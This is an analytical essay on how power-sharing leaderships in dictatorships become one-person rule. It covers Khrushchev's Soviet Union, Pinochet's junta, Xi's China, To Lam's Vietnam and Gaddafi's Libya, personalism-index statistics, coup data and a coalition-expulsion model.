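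Prestige is the least convincing part of Torigian's argument. Molotov was the most respected of the old leaders, and a Soviet editor told President Kennedy that Khrushchev believed Molotov would have won 95 per cent of the votes in a 1957 plebiscite. Torigian replies that this was why Khrushchev had to discredit him. But then a reputation could hurt a leader as easily as help him, and it hurt Malenkov in 1955 and Zhukov in October 1957. Compromising material was more useful, though mainly to whoever controlled the files. Khrushchev controlled them largely because his old associate Serov ran the KGB, so appointments and coercion were less separate than Torigian's argument suggests.

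He may also dismiss policy too quickly. He is right that Khrushchev's opponents had no common programme, and several of them insisted that they had no disagreement of principle. But six of the seven were leaders of the Council of Ministers, and Khrushchev had just broken up the ministries beneath it. Even if they disagreed about Stalin or Yugoslavia, they could see that their institution was losing power to Khrushchev's.

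Gill studies the same struggles through the norms that Soviet leaders developed for dealing with one another. Some of these norms clearly affected behaviour. In 1955 the leaders ruled that they needed the Presidium's permission to give speeches. In June 1957 Khrushchev's critics complained less about his policies than about his habit of deciding alone. They wanted members to take turns chairing the Presidium, and Malenkov told the plenum that the danger was concentrating too much power in any first secretary's hands. When Zhukov offered to arrest the majority, Suslov asked what crime they had committed, and Khrushchev did not take up the offer. The losers accepted the plenum's decision without trying to rally troops or crowds.

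In an earlier thesis (2016), Torigian concedes that institutions explain why losers rarely resisted and why the army never openly used force against united civilian leaders. This helps explain October 1957, when Zhukov lost despite his prestige and his army because the civilians agreed with one another. Soldiers had been decisive in 1953 and in June 1957, when the Presidium was divided or had armed police to fear, and both times one group of civilians had asked for their help.

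None of these norms stopped Khrushchev from accumulating posts. Before June 1957 his colleagues could see him breaking the rules, but they could enforce them only by removing him. When their attempt to do so failed, most of the people who might have objected were gone, and their replacements had just received their seats from him. The rule against combining the party leadership with the premiership had worked against Malenkov in 1953 because eight or nine independent men were willing to enforce it, and hardly any of them were left by 1958.

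## Other ruling groups compared: the later USSR, Chile, China and Libya

Ruling groups that collapse are better remembered than those that last, so anyone who judges from well-known cases will overestimate how often such groups collapse. Suppose 100 committees take power and 30 of them shrink to a single ruler. If historians write about 27 of those 30 but only 7 of the other 70, their readers will put the rate of collapse at 79 per cent instead of 30.

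This selection problem also distorts explanations. Ambitious colleagues with rival followings appear in all the cases described so far, but the forgotten committees presumably had them too. A condition helps to explain collapse only if it is less common among the groups that lasted. Leonid Brezhnev's colleagues in the Soviet Union and Augusto Pinochet's in Chile kept some control over their leading member for many years, while Xi Jinping's in China and Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya lost it. Comparing these cases cannot correct the rate, but it may show which conditions accompanied each outcome.

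### The Soviet Union after Khrushchev

By 1964 Khrushchev had led both the party and the government for six years, and he had begun to ignore his colleagues' votes. According to a CIA report of December 1964, Boris Ponomarev, a senior party official, complained that Khrushchev worked out policy with a few associates he chose himself instead of with a majority. Khrushchev had also made the Egyptian president, Nasser, a Hero of the Soviet Union after the Presidium had voted against it. A Central Committee member named Emelyanov gave Westerners much the same reasons for Khrushchev's removal, and neither man mentioned a particular crisis that had prompted it.

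Khrushchev was deciding alone when he overrode a vote, even on a matter as small as a medal. But his colleagues could still remove him, and in October 1964 they called him back from a Black Sea holiday. They had prepared better than his opponents had in 1957: the head of the KGB was already on their side, and they had sounded out members of the Central Committee. A plenum removed him on 14 October. The official news agency, quoted in Macau Daily Times' *This Day in History* (2014), said the plenum had accepted his request to leave because of age and poor health.

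Many of the people who voted Khrushchev out owed him their careers, which suggests that filling the Central Committee with appointees was not enough to keep a Soviet leader safe. He had since made those appointees insecure. In 1962, for instance, he split most regional party committees into separate industrial and agricultural committees, and many regional chiefs lost authority over one of the two sectors. Officials apparently supported a patron only as long as he protected their jobs.

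The plenum made Brezhnev party leader, and Alexei Kosygin became premier. The leaders agreed that one man should not hold both posts again, and no later Soviet party leader became premier.

Brezhnev gained power slowly. Kosygin lost standing after party conservatives stalled his economic reform of 1965. Brezhnev replaced about half of the regional leaders and Politburo members, including two men close to Kosygin, and in 1973 he brought the heads of the army, the KGB and the foreign ministry into the Politburo. By 1970 he wanted to remove Nikolai Podgorny, the head of state, but he could not count on enough votes in the Politburo until 1977, when he removed Podgorny and took the post himself.

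Brezhnev needed seven years to dismiss a colleague, so he was predominant in Gill's sense but hardly dominant. Power did gradually shift towards him, as Wesson had expected, but never enough for him to do without the Politburo. By the late 1970s he was also unwell, and his colleagues took over more of the daily decisions. Nobody tried to remove him, so it is unknown whether anyone could have. He had learned from Khrushchev's fall and mostly left officials in their jobs, which probably gave them little reason to try, and by the end the leadership was old and stagnant.

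### Chile's four commanders

On 11 September 1973 the commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew President Salvador Allende and formed a junta. Some of them expected the presidency to rotate, but by the end of 1974 Pinochet, the army commander, had taken it for himself. In the usual account, he then reduced the other commanders to a rubber stamp and used promotions and retirements to remove military rivals.

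In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros rejects this account and argues that the junta remained a collegial body to the end. He had believed the usual version at first, but changed his mind as he worked through the junta's legislative files and then the verbatim minutes of its meetings. People he interviewed had usually been evasive about the minutes or doubted that they existed, but a retired officer lent him the volumes. Earlier scholars had mostly had to infer what happened in the meetings from decrees, press reports and rumour.

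The junta's rules of 1974 and 1975 gave Pinochet executive power but left lawmaking to the four commanders, who had to agree unanimously. The commander of the navy, air force or police could therefore block any law Pinochet wanted.

Barros accepts the common argument that a single dictator cannot bind himself by law, because he can repeal any law that gets in his way. But a ruling group can bind its members, because repeal needs the consent of those who would lose by it. Pinochet could not abolish the unanimity rule without the consent of the colleagues it protected.

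Pinochet later tried to take over legislation as well, but the navy and air force commanders stopped him. Barros reads the 1980 constitution as the compromise that ended this dispute. It created a constitutional court that could overrule the junta, and it required a plebiscite in 1988 on the junta's candidate for president. The junta nominated Pinochet, and he lost. That night, before the government admitted defeat, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the opposition had won. Pinochet handed over to an elected president in March 1990.

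The dismissal of Gustavo Leigh in July 1978 is the hardest event to reconcile with Barros's argument. Leigh was Pinochet's most outspoken critic on the junta, and Pinochet removed him with the agreement of the navy and police commanders. Most of the air force's generals left too. Leigh had used his veto, and it evidently did not protect him. But his successor, Matthei, was also an air force officer, with the same veto and command of the same aircraft. When Octavian expelled Lepidus, by contrast, he took over Lepidus's legions, and nobody replaced Lepidus as triumvir.

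The veto also covered only legislation. Pinochet ran the ministries and commanded the army, and the secret police reported to him. The usual account of how he treated rivals within the army is probably right. The commanders' ability to restrain one another also did little for anyone else. Barros finds that before the constitution took effect, no institution could restrain the junta when its members agreed, and that the courts failed to protect people from the mass repression after the coup.

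Minutes are also incomplete evidence, since they record objections that members raised in the room but not bargains they had struck beforehand. Still, Pinochet could not legislate alone at any point in sixteen and a half years, so Chile does not meet the test for one-person rule. It is much more doubtful that the other three junta members could have dismissed him, since he had the army behind him.

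### China's retired leaders

After Mao died in 1976, China's leaders shared power for more than thirty years, though they did not each command an armed service and had no unanimity rule. Leber, Carothers and Reichert (2023), in *When Can Dictators Go It Alone?*, credit the "old guard" of retired leaders, party elders and other members of the outgoing generation. They argue that a new leader is less likely to concentrate power while these people can still oversee him. The old guard have experience and loyal followers in office, according to The World's summary of the argument, but they need to trust one another enough to act together.

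In 1987 and again in 1989, Deng Xiaoping and other elders of the Chinese Communist Party forced out its general secretary, although Deng never held that post. When Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002, he remained head of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, for almost two more years, and his allies limited what his successor, Hu Jintao, could do. Hu gave up both posts at once in 2012. By then many of the elders who had checked him were very old or had retired, and Xi Jinping took over with few people above him.

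Xi began an anti-corruption campaign that removed many powerful officials. In 2018 he had the two-term limit on the presidency abolished, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader. Leber and colleagues treat the purges as a consequence of the power he already had, and he could hardly have started them without considerable power. The purges probably also added to his power, since by 2018 some of the people best placed to object had lost their jobs or gone to prison.

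CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, another member of the Central Military Commission. Both lost their seats in August. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that this left two active members, including Xi, on a commission that once had seven.

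At the end of October the Central Committee met and confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior party members, including Zhang. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) lists 162 full and 117 alternate members as attending. The party had named 376 people to the committee in 2022, so 97 were missing. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reports that many of them are believed to be under investigation. The committee promoted Zhang Shengmin, a general prominent in the anti-corruption campaign, to the Politburo. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that the five military seats were still empty after the meeting.

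Political watchers expect Xi to seek a fourth term in 2027, and few think he will name a successor. Neil Thomas, an analyst interviewed by NPR, sees the meeting as a sign that Xi is still not comfortable with the party he leads, but a dominant ruler can worry about his subordinates, as Stalin did. Xi removed the country's top general without visible resistance, which is strong evidence that nobody else in the leadership can stop him. China most probably meets the test for one-person rule, although only an attempt to remove Xi would settle the question.

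### Vietnam combines its top posts

Vietnam kept its top offices separate for longer than its neighbours. When Radio Free Asia's *Việt Nam* (2024) compared the remaining communist states in November 2024, Vietnam was the only one where the party leader and head of state were different people, but this is no longer the case.

To Lam, a former Vietnamese minister of public security, had been a leading enforcer of the previous party leader's anti-corruption campaign. He became state president in May 2024 and party leader that August, after that leader died in office. Within three months he gave up the presidency, under pressure according to the German broadcaster DW. He regained it on 7 April 2026. *Vietnam elects Communist Party leader To Lam as president* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that all 495 deputies present voted for him. Reuters' *Vietnam's top leader To Lam wins state presidency* (2026)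 calls the vote a break with the country's traditional collective leadership.

One man had been both general secretary and state president before, but only to fill a vacancy. Nguyen (2026), in *Can Vietnam’s powerful new leadership deliver its development goals?*, points out that To Lam is the first general secretary since the reforms of the 1980s to start a term with both posts. The prime minister is still someone else, Le Minh Hung. In his inaugural speech, Hung promised a government united under the party with To Lam "as its core", and a close ally of To Lam took over Hung's former job running party appointments. Thuy Dung (2026), in *General Secretary To Lam unanimously elected as State President of Viet Nam*, notes that To Lam also heads the party's military commission. He still held both top posts on 23 November 2026, when he gave the previous president and prime minister their retirement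 papers, according to VietNamNet's *Top leader presents retirement decisions to senior officials* (2026).

In 1953 Malenkov's colleagues made him give up one of his two main posts, and he never recovered it. To Lam's colleagues made him do the same in 2024, but he regained the post after eighteen months. The old-guard theory may explain the difference. To Lam's predecessor was dead, and the anti-corruption campaign had already forced out two presidents and a chairman of the National Assembly, who might otherwise have retired with some influence. It is too early to say that To Lam's colleagues cannot remove him.

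### Libya's Revolutionary Command Council

In September 1969 a group of young officers overthrew the Libyan king and set up a Revolutionary Command Council of twelve soldiers. Gaddafi, who was 27, became chairman. For the next few years the membership hardly changed, and he seemed to be giving power away. Another member, Major Abdessalam Jallud, took over as prime minister in 1972. In 1974 Gaddafi dropped his remaining administrative duties to work on revolutionary theory, but he stayed commander-in-chief of the armed forces.

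In 1975 several council members and other army officers tried and failed to overthrow Gaddafi. He purged the council, which fell from twelve members to five, and sidelined the official party. In 1977 he abolished the council. By then a new and more obedient General People's Congress had taken its place. He also stopped recruiting officers mainly for their professional skill and began to put members of his tribe, and later his family, into sensitive security posts.

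Libya comes closer to Tullock's account of a shrinking junta than any of the Roman or Soviet cases, but it shrank much faster than he described. By his arithmetic, a council of twelve could have gone through ten failed attempts and still had two members left, whereas Gaddafi needed only one failed attempt to become sole ruler. He learned from it which colleagues he could not trust, and the others saw what happened to people who tried. He could therefore take steps in a few months that would have provoked a coup the year before.

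Gaddafi continued to build protection against his own army. When an air force unit at Tobruk rebelled in 1980, he needed East German advisers to help put the rebellion down. Afterwards he armed "revolutionary committees" and set up several overlapping paramilitary forces, including a brigade under one of his sons. After another failed coup in 1993, he relied on a special guard alone to protect the regime. He ruled until an uprising and civil war in 2011.

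### Comparing the conditions

| | USSR, 1964–82 | Chile, 1973–90 | China since 1976 | Libya, 1969–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed backing independent of the leader | Weak; army and KGB answered to the party leadership | Strong; navy, air force and police had their own commanders | Some, through elders with military ties | Weak; Gaddafi was commander-in-chief |
| Power to block the leader | Majority vote in the Politburo | Veto for each commander over laws | Informal influence of elders | None after 1975 |
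| Divided top offices | Party leader never premier | Presidency separate from law-making | Mostly combined from 1993 | Separate prime minister from 1972 |
| Elders able to intervene | No | No | Yes, until about 2012 | No |
| Failed challenge | None known | Leigh's opposition, ending in 1978 | None known | Coup of 1975 |
| Result | Predominant leader, working Politburo | Predominant leader, working junta | Probably one-person rule | One-person rule |

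Whether the top offices are divided is the poorest guide to whether one person will end up ruling alone. Gaddafi gave up the premiership and still became sole ruler, because he kept the army. From 1993 China's party leader was also president and usually head of the military commission, yet power-sharing lasted almost two more decades. A rule against combining posts does give some warning, since colleagues can all see when someone breaks it. But the warning helps only if they can act on it, and Khrushchev's colleagues could not in 1958.

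Veto rights look much more promising, but partly because colleagues who can block the leader are by definition not under one-person rule, so it is more useful to ask how a veto survives. In Chile, it probably survived because the armed services were separate. The triumvirs also had separate armies and ended up fighting, but a Roman general could suddenly become stronger by winning over a rival's soldiers. Pinochet could not make the navy part of the army by dismissing an admiral. The balance between the services barely changed from year to year, so their commanders had little reason to attack pre-emptively.

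Elders fit the Chinese case well but do not explain the other survivors. Brezhnev had no retired leaders watching him, since Khrushchev was living in isolation outside Moscow and the party had expelled Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich. Elders also die, and replacing them requires each leader to retire with his influence largely intact. A leader who stays in office for life never becomes an elder who can watch his successors.

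Leaders gained power most quickly after challenges to them failed, in Libya after 1975 and in Moscow after June 1957. Dictators on average become more powerful after a failed coup, as happened in Libya. But the Chilean junta survived Leigh's defeat, and Xi reached his position without any known attempt to overthrow him.

The four cases could be explained in many other ways. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four countries can cover at most four of them. The countries also differed in size, ideology, foreign support and how badly the leading man wanted to rule alone. Knowing that a veto held also makes it easy to call it strong.

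The result also depends on the date of the comparison. In 1974, the same table could have listed Libya among the lasting collective leaderships. In 2011, China would have looked like the best example, and Vietnam might have qualified as late as 2025.

A better method is to choose cases by a rule that does not depend on how they ended. Leber and colleagues came closer to this by assembling a set of authoritarian leadership transitions. In an earlier conference version, *When Do Dictators Go It Alone?*, they tested their theory on 60 of these transitions and included case studies of China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Vietnam. However, their cases begin when one leader succeeds another, so they are less useful for understanding a junta whose members all take power on the same day.

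## Statistics on dictatorships since 1946

Including every dictatorship in a given period avoids choosing cases by how they ended. *Power Concentration* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) follows 280 dictatorial regimes between 1946 and 2010 and scores each leader, year by year, on how much control he had over the people who had helped him into power. Their book *How Dictatorships Work* defines a regime as an unbroken run of years in which the same group governs by the same basic rules, so one regime can have several leaders.

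### The personalism index

The yearly score is the personalism index, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines eight indicators, each present or absent in a given year.

| Area | Indicator | Example or typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Party and office | Leader controls appointments to high office | Mobutu, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, constantly rotated top officials |
| Party and office | Leader creates a new party to support him | He or a close ally founds it after taking power |
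| Party and office | Leader chooses the party's executive committee | By the early 1950s Mátyás Rákosi decided who sat on Hungary's Politburo |
| Party and office | The committee is absent or approves whatever he decides | No reports of disagreement over policy |
| Security forces | Leader personally controls the security police | He puts a relative or close friend in charge |
| Security forces | Leader creates an armed force loyal to himself | Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard in Iraq |
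| Security forces | Leader promotes loyal officers | Promotions favour his own ethnic, regional or party group |
| Security forces | Leader purges officers | He imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |

Simply counting the indicators would give a common step, such as appointing loyal ministers, the same weight as a rare one. Geddes and colleagues instead use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from questions of unequal difficulty. In their version, the chance that a leader shows indicator *j* is

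P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is his personal power, which nobody can observe directly. Each indicator has its own *a* and *b*. The difficulty, *b*, is the level of power at which half of leaders show the indicator, and *a* is how sharply the indicator separates stronger leaders from weaker ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loyal appointments have a difficulty of −1 and purges a difficulty of 1, and that *a* is 2 for both. A leader whose power is 0 then has an 88 per cent chance of making loyal appointments and a 12 per cent chance of purging officers. The model estimates all these quantities together and converts each leader's power to the 0 to 1 scale.

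The results match some histories well. China's score was low after the Communists won in 1949, rose in the 1950s, fell after the failure of Mao's Great Leap Forward and rose steeply during the Cultural Revolution. Vietnam's score rose from the mid-1970s, when Le Duan and a few supporters pushed aside other veteran communists, and fell when he died in 1986.

Other scores are harder to accept. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* reports a score of 0, the lowest in the data, for Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 25 years after independence. Few people would call him weak within his own government. Brezhnev shows none of the eight indicators in his 18 years in power, although he replaced about half of the Soviet Union's regional leaders. The index seems to miss leaders who gain influence slowly and within the rules.

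The coding can also contain historians' mistakes, because the coders relied heavily on published accounts. Geddes and colleagues describe Pinochet as "quick to concentrate power in his own hands", a view Barros rejected after reading the Chilean junta's minutes. If the coders used the same histories, Chile's score is probably too high.

### The usual order of power grabs

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda separate the eight indicators again to see which ones appear first. Of their 466 leaders, 166 began on the civilian side by appointing loyalists to high office, and 83 per cent of those did so in their first year. Only 17 began by creating a party. In the security forces, 139 began only by promoting loyalists. Another 89 promoted loyalists and, in the same year, either carried out a purge or took personal control of the security police.

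Purges rarely come first. Only seven leaders started with a purge alone, and they lasted 3.7 years on average. The 29 leaders who purged the security forces as their second step did so about six years after the first and lasted 16 years on average. Stalin followed the same order, placing supporters in the party bureaucracy from 1922 and having his main rivals shot in the 1930s.

Those averages are biased in favor of appointing first and purging later. A leader who falls in his third year cannot purge anyone in his seventh, so the late purgers include only men who had already survived for years. A better test would take leaders who had lasted seven years and compare those who then purged with those who did not.

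*Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation* (Cheung 2024) examines the order in which 386 leaders between 1946 and 2004 used different methods to consolidate power. It sorts the methods into three types and estimates how likely a leader using one type is to move to each of the others. A leader's last step helps predict his next one by more than outside circumstances can explain, so order matters.

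Cheung concludes that leaders choose steps that make later, more disruptive ones possible, and criticises scholars who explain one-person rule mainly by colleagues' failure to resist. One example is Mahathir Mohamad, the prime minister of Malaysia. His party had strong rules and a long history of controlling its politicians, but from the mid-1980s he bypassed it through personal appointments, rule changes and new policy channels. By the late 1990s he could depose his deputy. But this pattern does not prove that leaders plan so far ahead. Appointing a loyal police chief makes it easier to arrest a rival later, even if the leader had no rival in mind at the time.

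A fifth of the leaders, 93 of the 466, took none of the eight steps. Apart from Brezhnev and Sangoulé Lamizana, who ruled Burkina Faso for 14 years, they lasted 2.7 years on average. Some may have been content to share power, but most probably had too little time or strength to take more of it.

### Rising power or disappearing weaklings?

The average index rises quickly during leaders' first years in office and levels off after about twenty years. The average covers fewer leaders with each additional year in office, because the mean tenure in these data is 8.81 years and the median is only 5. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that leaders gain power over their colleagues.

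Suppose one leader always scores 0.6 and another always scores 0.2. Their average is 0.4. If the weaker leader loses office after two years, the average rises to 0.6, although neither has gained power.

When Geddes and colleagues pool all leaders, the index for a regime's first leader rises by nearly 0.15 over his first three years. When they compare each first leader only with himself, it rises by almost 0.09, so about three-fifths of the increase remains after they remove fixed differences between strong and weak leaders. Even the smaller figure may be too high for a typical new leader, because a leader whose colleagues are taking power back from him is more likely to lose office, and the data then omit the rest of his decline.

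Later leaders of the same regime gain less than 0.02 in their first three years by the second method. Geddes and colleagues suggest that the first leader's associates know how to run an army or a revolution but have no experience of restraining a dictator, while their successors have seen what can go wrong. This fits how quickly Stalin's heirs took one of Malenkov's two posts from him, though their experience did not help them against Khrushchev.

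Early gains also tend to lead to further gains. Leaders whose scores rose a lot in their first three years gained another 0.06 between years four and ten, and those who gained little early did not catch up. First leaders who scored in the top third during their first three years stayed in office for 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third. Personal control may have kept the high scorers in office, or advantages they started with, such as a popular following, may have produced both the control and the longer tenure.

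### Divided founders

Leaders gain most when the people who brought them to power were already divided. Geddes and colleagues argue that a leader can then bargain with each faction separately, and that factions which distrust one another struggle to organise a believable threat to remove him.

The main example is Islam Karimov, the last Communist leader of Soviet Uzbekistan. He had no strong following, and the heads of the powerful regional clans supported him because they distrusted one another. In 1991 he banned the Communist Party, through which the clans had shared out jobs, and he soon abolished the office of his chief rival, the vice-president. The other clans did not defend those who lost power. In 1998 Karimov dismissed Jurabekov, the strongest clan leader, but reinstated him a few months later, after an assassination attempt attributed to Jurabekov. Clans that could not frighten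 Karimov had no such protection. In 2004 he dismissed Jurabekov permanently.

There is no direct measure of how united each founding group was, so Geddes and colleagues use signs that were visible before the group took power. A party that existed by then suggests unity. An army led into government by a major or someone more junior was probably divided, since generals in a disciplined army would not take orders from someone of that rank. A popular uprising also suggests a divided army, because a united one would have crushed the protests or taken power itself.

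| Founding group | First leaders who gained power within three years | Average rise in the index, three years | Average rise, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party existed before the takeover | 32% | 0.053 | 0.089 |
| No such party | 47% | 0.098 | 0.163 |
| More united army | 38% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Highly divided army | 54% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The army result may partly reflect how the index is built. Two of its indicators cover promotions for officers from the leader's own group and purges of officers from other groups, and both are easier to find in an army that had already split along group lines. The party result is in the same direction and is less affected by this problem.

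Divided armies also help explain why the index counts founding a party as a power grab. A later chapter of *How Dictatorships Work* reports that leaders whose armed supporters are divided are more likely to create parties, and that doing so protects them from coups. The new party gives them unarmed supporters to counterbalance the armed ones.

Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that regime members who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even when he shares power with many of them. In a large group, even members who agree with one another may each leave the dangerous work of resisting to someone else. That is harder in a group of three, where a member who does nothing leaves only one person to resist the leader.

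### After a failed coup

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point out that a failed coup gives a leader both a motive and an opportunity to weaken his colleagues. Gaddafi, for example, purged his council after the failed coup of 1975. Escribà-Folch, Timoneda and a co-author have tested this on 139 failed coups, using data from 114 countries between 1946 and 2010.

The index rises by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when the leader survives one. In the main model, the average score rises 36 per cent, from 0.366 at the time of a failed coup to 0.497 two years later. The largest changes are in the security forces, and they include more than purges.

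In October 1972 four junior officers from southern Benin overthrew the civilian president and put a northerner, Major Mathieu Kérékou, in charge. Two southern captains, Janvier Assogba and Michel Aikpé, took important ministries. Assogba led a badly prepared attack in January 1975 and went to prison when it failed. That June Kérékou removed Aikpé, whose faction he feared, and Aikpé was shot dead. By the end of the year Kérékou had founded a ruling party and taken command of the armed forces, and his score had risen from 0.23 to 0.65.

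Leaders who face coups may differ from other leaders in ways that would have raised their scores anyway, so the three researchers use synthetic controls, which compare each leader with a weighted average of others. For example, if a leader scored 0.3 before the coup, an average that gives two-thirds of the weight to a leader at 0.2 and one-third to a leader at 0.5 would match him. The method chooses weights that match his score throughout the period before the coup. The weighted average after that date estimates what his score would have been without the coup.

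They applied this method to 23 leaders who survived a failed coup and had no successful coup within three years of it. They drew the comparison leaders from 39 cases with a successful coup but no failed one, reasoning that luck partly decides which coups succeed. After twelve months, the leaders who survived failed coups scored 0.06 higher than their mixtures of comparison leaders, which is more than the score ordinarily grows in six years. Assassination attempts and new civil wars produced no comparable jump, so danger alone does not seem enough to cause one. The long-run effect is weaker and close to the limit of what the data can detect.

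Algeria shows why cause and effect are still hard to separate. Houari Boumédiène took power in 1965 with a 26-member Council of the Revolution. In June 1967 he stopped convening it because his opponents outnumbered him, and on 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five of its members. Four days later the army chief, Tahar Zbiri, attempted a coup and failed. The council had shrunk to 14 members by 1970 and eight by 1978, but Boumédiène had started to sideline it before the coup attempt, which was partly a reaction to that. Across all the cases, however, scores were falling slightly before failed coups, so most of the later jump was probably not a continuation of earlier gains.

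The political scientists Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell are more hopeful. They argue that a leader who has survived a coup may liberalise to remove the grievances behind it, and may also gain legitimacy, foreign goodwill and a stronger economy. Their evidence concerns complete transitions to democracy, which are rare, whereas the index records smaller changes within dictatorships. Both findings could be true if a few leaders liberalise and more tighten their control. The personalism data would tend to miss the leaders who liberalise, because a country leaves the data when it becomes a democracy. Even so, personalisation looks like the more common response.

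### How dictators lose office

Colleagues remain the main danger to a dictator. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counts 316 leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could determine how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of these, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

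Svolik's total leaves out natural deaths, hereditary successions and most removals by a ruling body's vote, so the 68 per cent is not a share of all dictators. He does count Khrushchev's fall in 1964 as a removal by insiders, although the Central Committee voted on it. McGovern (2016) reports in *Dictators Who Dominate* that about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data lost power unconstitutionally, so insiders removed roughly 45 per cent of all of them.

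Geddes and colleagues find that only about half of dictators' exits also end the regime. When the regime survives, military coups account for about a quarter of the changes of leader, and deaths, party decisions and enforced term limits account for most of the rest. Leaders have good reason to resist even an orderly replacement, because a fifth of dictators are in prison or dead within a year of losing office and another fifth flee the country.

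If leaders gain power over their colleagues with time, the risk of a coup should fall the longer they rule. Svolik expects leaders who become safe from their allies to leave office in other ways. Stalin, for example, died of a stroke, and a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein.

The tenure figures fit this expectation. In Svolik's data, according to McGovern, the median dictator lasted 3.5 years, the mean was 7.2 years, and about 10 per cent lasted twenty years or more. If the yearly risk of losing office were constant, a median of 3.5 years would leave only about 2 per cent in office after twenty. Leaders who survived their first year had a median tenure of six years, compared with the 4.5 expected under a constant risk. The risk therefore falls with time in office. However, these figures cover every kind of exit, and, as with the rising index, the pattern may arise because survivors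 grow stronger or because vulnerable leaders leave office first.

### How often does shared power become one-person rule?

Neither Geddes and colleagues nor Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report how many regimes that began with shared power ended with one man in control. The nearest figure is that about 41 per cent of first leaders increased their personal power within three years. This differs from the rate at which collective leaderships collapse, because some of those leaders were dominant from the start, others gained a little power but could still be removed, and some of the remaining 59 per cent may have gained control later.

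Counts of how dictators left office give a rough limit on how many achieved one-person rule. A dictator whom insiders removed did not have one-person rule when he fell, so at least 45 per cent of dictators were still removable at the end. The limit is loose because some of the insiders were junior soldiers rather than members of the ruling group, and because many leaders who died in office may also have been removable. Svolik calls the rise from first among equals to invincible autocrat "both possible and unlikely", whereas Tullock claims that juntas characteristically shrink to one man. Svolik's judgment is based partly on a formal model, but the data give Tullock's claim little support.

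Someone could make a direct estimate from the yearly scores by counting how many regimes that started below a chosen level, such as 0.2, later passed a much higher one. The result would depend on the two cut-offs and on how to treat regimes that fell before their leaders had time to gain power.

The index used in these studies ends in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping took over in China. An older classification, which gives each regime a single label, suggests personal rule was spreading by then. In *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), CNAS puts the personalist share of dictatorships at 23 per cent in 1988 and 40 per cent in 2010, and expects the trend to have continued. But this share can grow without any collective leadership collapsing, if juntas give way to democracies and new dictators rule alone from the start. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that such fixed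 labels hide the gradual concentration of authority, which also happens outside personalist dictatorships. Records of coups are more up to date, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis on irregular changes of leader, cites a count of 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Such counts do not show how power was shared beforehand.

The data are hard to apply to groups of three or four, mainly because they list only one leader per country at a time. Coders looking at Moscow in the summer of 1953 would have had to choose between Malenkov and Khrushchev, and the data would not have shown Beria's arrest as the loss of one partner out of ten. The indicators also concern control over armies, parties and police forces with thousands of members. The data therefore give some reason to expect that divided partners will be easier to dominate and that a failed challenge will strengthen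 its target, but they cannot be used to estimate how large either effect would be among three people. To learn how quickly small groups shrink, researchers would need yearly membership figures for many ruling councils, like those for Algeria's.

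## Models of who removes whom in a small group

Data on groups of three or four rulers are scarce, so economists have tried to deduce from a few assumptions which members would remove which others. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) presents the best-known model, and their later reply to Tullock builds on it. In this model, three rivals who distrust one another are usually safer than two.

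### The rule

In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, a number that might represent troops, votes or followers, and everyone knows everyone else's number. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can permanently expel the rest, without losses or risk of failure. The remaining members share the benefits of office in proportion to their power. They may then expel one another in the same way, because nobody can make a binding promise not to.

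A group is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the rest. A subgroup is able if it has more than half the power. It is willing only if it would itself last, since otherwise some of its members would be helping to bring about their own removal. The definition refers to itself, so it has to be applied from the smallest groups upwards:

1. A single ruler is self-enforcing.
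2. A larger group is self-enforcing unless it contains a smaller subgroup that has more than half its power and is itself self-enforcing.
3. If a group fails this test, the survivors are the qualifying subgroup with the least total power.

The third step follows from how survivors share. Any two subgroups that each hold more than half the power must have at least one member in common, and any common member gets a larger share in the subgroup with less total power. The other members of that weaker subgroup would get nothing if the stronger one won. Every member of the weaker subgroup therefore prefers it to the stronger one.

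### Two, three and four members

If two partners have powers of 4 and 5, the stronger has more than half of the total and expels the weaker. The same happens with any unequal pair, however small the difference.

Now add a third member, so that the powers are 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, and nobody has more than 6. Any two members could expel the third, but the pair would then collapse:

| Attackers | Victim | Next removal |
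|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 expels 4 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 5 expels 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 expels 3 |

A group of three is self-enforcing whenever no member has more than half the power. If two members removed the third, the weaker of the two would be removed next, so he refuses to take part and all three stay. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

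In a group of four, the strongest member may be the one expelled. Suppose the members' powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker members have 12 between them, enough to expel the strongest, and they can then share power safely. The strongest member would like to ally with two of them instead, but any two have at most 9 between them, so he could expel both afterwards, and he has no way to convince them that he wouldn't.

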